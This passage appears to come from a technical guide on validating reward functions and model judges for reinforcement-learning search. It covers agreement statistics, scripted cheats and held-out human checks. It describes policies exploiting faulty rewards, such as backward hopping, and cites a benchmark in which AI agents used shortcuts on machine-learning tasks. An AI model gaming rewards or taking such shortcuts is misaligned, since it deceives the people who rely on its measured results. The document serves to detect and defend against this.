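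*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used real human labels. An author compared 148 pairs of videos of a simulated lunar lander, and participants saw 15 of the pairs while they adjusted the eight weights of a reward function. Agents trained with the resulting reward functions landed on the target 63% of the time if the participant had seen the coefficient and 20% otherwise. The size of this effect is very uncertain because one group had six people and the other had five.

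The number of rollouts needed depends on what the coefficient is for. In the hunger-and-thirst world, coefficients from 12 rollouts correlated strongly with those from 1,200. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues recommend choosing rollouts that show clearly different behavior. They produced theirs by training agents partway on different reward functions.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues used the coefficient for a harder task in Gran Turismo, which was to predict before training which drivers the judge would prefer. They needed about 100 stored preferences to predict this comfortably better than chance. A sample can be large enough to measure agreement on existing rollouts well but too small to predict how new policies will behave.

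### What 60 labelled pairs can support

Suppose people have labelled 60 pairs of rollouts and a metric agrees with them on 45. The coefficient is 0.5, and the agreement rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 84%.

This rules out a metric that is no better than a coin toss. It doesn't show whether the metric is as good as a second person, because the interval includes both the 79% agreement between people in Gran Turismo and a mediocre 65%. Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side would take roughly 290 pairs.

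The normal model of selection shows what this uncertainty means for a search. In that model, an agreement rate a corresponds to a correlation of

r = sin(π(a − ½))

| Agreement | Correlation | Expected quality of the best of 40, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.53 |
| 84% | 0.88 | 1.90 |

Even at the low end, selecting with the metric beats choosing at random, as long as the metric has no exploitable flaws. The result therefore supports using the metric to narrow 40 policies to a few for a person to choose from, but not returning the top-scoring policy without review.

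Using a metric as a training reward requires stronger evidence than using it to sort results. Liang and colleagues argue that the harder a decision optimises a score, the more accurate the score must be. In their tests, the RoboReward model was among the best at filtering finished attempts, although it rarely detected when a robot lost progress. Its scores are good enough for sorting recordings, but an agent trained on them could learn to ignore setbacks.

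The interval also assumes the pairs are independent. Twelve rollouts yield 66 pairs, but each rollout appears in 11 of them, so one misjudged rollout can change many comparisons. Taking 60 pairs from many different policies is safer than taking them from a dozen rollouts.

### Test the best policies separately

A metric's average agreement with people over all policies can hide poor agreement on the policies that matter. Suppose that in the same example, 30 of the 60 pairs compare weak policies and 30 compare strong ones. The metric might agree with people on 27 of the weak pairs and 18 of the strong ones. The total is still 45, but agreement on the strong pairs is only 60%, with an interval from 42% to 75%. The metric may therefore do no better than chance on strong policies, which are the ones a search has to choose between at the end.

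Something similar happened in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. The judge's average difference from the benchmark score roughly doubled to 0.42 on high-scoring policies. The paper suggests that this could limit how good a policy an unsupervised search can find.

A metric's scores can be far off even when its ranking is right, as when a judge rates every good policy 0.4 too low. Comparing strong policies in pairs tests the ranking directly. One can find these policies by running a short search with the metric, then label pairs drawn from its top quarter and from a few policies that people like but the metric ranks low. Without the low-ranked policies, the test would miss good behaviour that the metric undervalues.

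### Use known successes, failures and cheats

Some tests use rollouts whose quality is already clear. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that revises one reward function at a time and stores successful and failed rollouts from earlier rounds. Before training on a revised reward, CARD checks whether the stored successes earn more than the failures. Ideally, every success would earn more than every failure, but CARD accepts a reward that orders them correctly more than 80% of the time. If a reward fails this check, CARD returns it to the language model without training on it.

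CARD compares the average reward per step, because successful episodes often end early. A robot that succeeds in 100 steps at 1 point each earns 100 in total, while one that fails for 500 steps at 0.5 points each earns 250, so the average ranks the success higher but the total does not.

The same check works for a metric if there are stored successes and failures, and if something other than the metric decides which is which. CARD doesn't have both in its first round, so it can't use the check then. In BIRD's version of CARD, Meta-World's success flag separates successes from failures, and on benchmarks without such a flag, the check passes every reward.

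The examples also have to be hard enough. While developing ERA-U, BIRD's unsupervised method, the researchers tried a check that passed a candidate reward if it scored a scripted expert above a random policy. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, and they later dropped it. Almost any reward related to the task will score an expert above a random policy, so passing such a test is weak evidence that the reward is good.

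Scripted cheats are more revealing. A scripted cheat is a rollout that a person designs to score well on a faulty metric, such as the backward hopping that earned a high reward on HumanoidBench. It requires no training.

| Scripted rollout | Correct result | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The ant runs in a fast circle | Far below a straight run | Measuring speed in the robot's own coordinates |
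| The robot enters the target zone without the cube | No success | Measuring the robot's position instead of the cube's |
| The agent walks away until a creature disappears | No defeat | Counting disappearances, as CODE-SHARP's faulty checks did |
| The robot opens the cabinet, then knocks it shut | Below a cabinet left open, if that is the goal | Counting only the furthest opening |
| The robot wipes a table with an empty gripper | No success | Rewarding the motion instead of its effect |

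For metrics written in code, editing a table of recorded states is even easier. One can take a rollout in which the robot pushes a cube into the target zone and replace every cube position with the starting one. If the score stays the same, the metric doesn't measure the cube's movement.

Liang and colleagues deliberately collected real executions that random sampling would rarely produce: the robot moves but has no effect, uses the wrong object or destination, or succeeds and then undoes its work. In one video, a robot putting books back knocks over the shelf after 19.6 seconds, which should reduce its score to zero. Of nine models whose scores they plotted, five lowered the score when the shelf fell, and two ended with a higher score than before the fall. When attempts failed because they had no effect or broke an instruction, three of the models gave at least half of them a final score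 as high as a typical completed attempt's.

Comparing a self-written metric with a trivial score, such as elapsed time or total movement, is a useful check. Some studies test a progress score by checking whether it rises during successful videos. Liang and colleagues included a score that measured only elapsed time, and it got a perfect 1.000 on this test, better than any of the models. If a trivial score does as well as the self-written metric on a set of test rollouts, the set needs harder examples.

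A metric that passes tests against a list of cheats may still reward cheats that aren't on the list. The search may find these, so it is worth watching its top-scoring results and adding any new cheat to the tests for the next metric.

### Compare metrics from other models and other wordings

A metric can be compared with a second one, written by another language model from the same description or by the same model from a reworded description. When both metrics score the same stored rollouts, the pairs of rollouts they rank differently show where the description is ambiguous or one of the metrics is wrong. Those pairs are good ones for a person to judge, though how often the metrics agree with the person on them will understate how well the metrics do in general.

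Wording can make a large difference to a model's judgments. Liang and colleagues queried one model, Jev 1.14, with pairs of images and with whole sequences. The two methods agreed on whether the robot was making progress in only about two thirds of cases.

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than disagreement. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judges from different companies, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, gave the same verdict on whether AI agents had used shortcuts in 93.6% of machine-learning task runs. People also labelled 31 mostly difficult runs. In 23 of these, the judges agreed with each other and all the labels were clear, but the judges' verdict matched the person's in only 18 of those 23. These runs were too unusual to show the judges' overall accuracy, but they are another example of different models making the same mistakes.

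Reversing the objective is a stronger test than rewording it. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to write rewards for unfolding the shirt. The model wrote code that measured how much the image changed from one frame to the next, which would reward folding the shirt or waving it about as well as unfolding it.

The same test can apply to a self-written metric. If the objective is to open a drawer, the model should also write a metric for closing it, and the two metrics should rank rollouts with open and closed drawers in opposite orders. If they don't, at least one probably measures activity instead of the outcome.

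For model judges, Memmel and colleagues propose describing what happened separately from judging whether it was right. In one call, the model describes the video without seeing the instruction, though it gets a list of objects to pay attention to. In another, it writes down what success would look like and compares the description with that. This makes the judge less likely to assume that the robot did what it was asked to do.

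### Keep one human measure out of the search

The last safeguard is a human check that the search never uses to rank candidates or give feedback to the generator. The check can be a formula, but a person can also watch the final candidates or set limits in advance, as Ma, Subramanian and colleagues did for contact with other cars and time spent off the track in Gran Turismo.

The measure should use new rollouts. In one experiment in *SEES*, for example, each task has 50 starting states: 20 for training, 5 for approving changes in each of three rounds, and 15 for the final evaluation. The system never uses those last 15 to choose tasks, train policies or select versions. On one group of ten tasks, the success rate from these final evaluation states rose from 66% to 86%.

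The final measure also has to differ from the self-written metric, because testing from new starting states doesn't correct a metric that measures the wrong thing. The final measure should cover what the metric leaves out, such as peak force or an unnatural gait.

When several policies are compared, the highest score tends to overestimate how good that policy is (the optimizer's curse). Someone who uses the final measure to pick the best policy should therefore score the winner again on fresh rollouts before reporting how good it is.

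Similarly, once a developer has rewritten the metric to remove its disagreements with the human labels from earlier steps, those labels can no longer show how well the new version works. If no finalist passes the final check and the developer changes the metric in response, that check has become part of the search too, and the next finalists need a new one.
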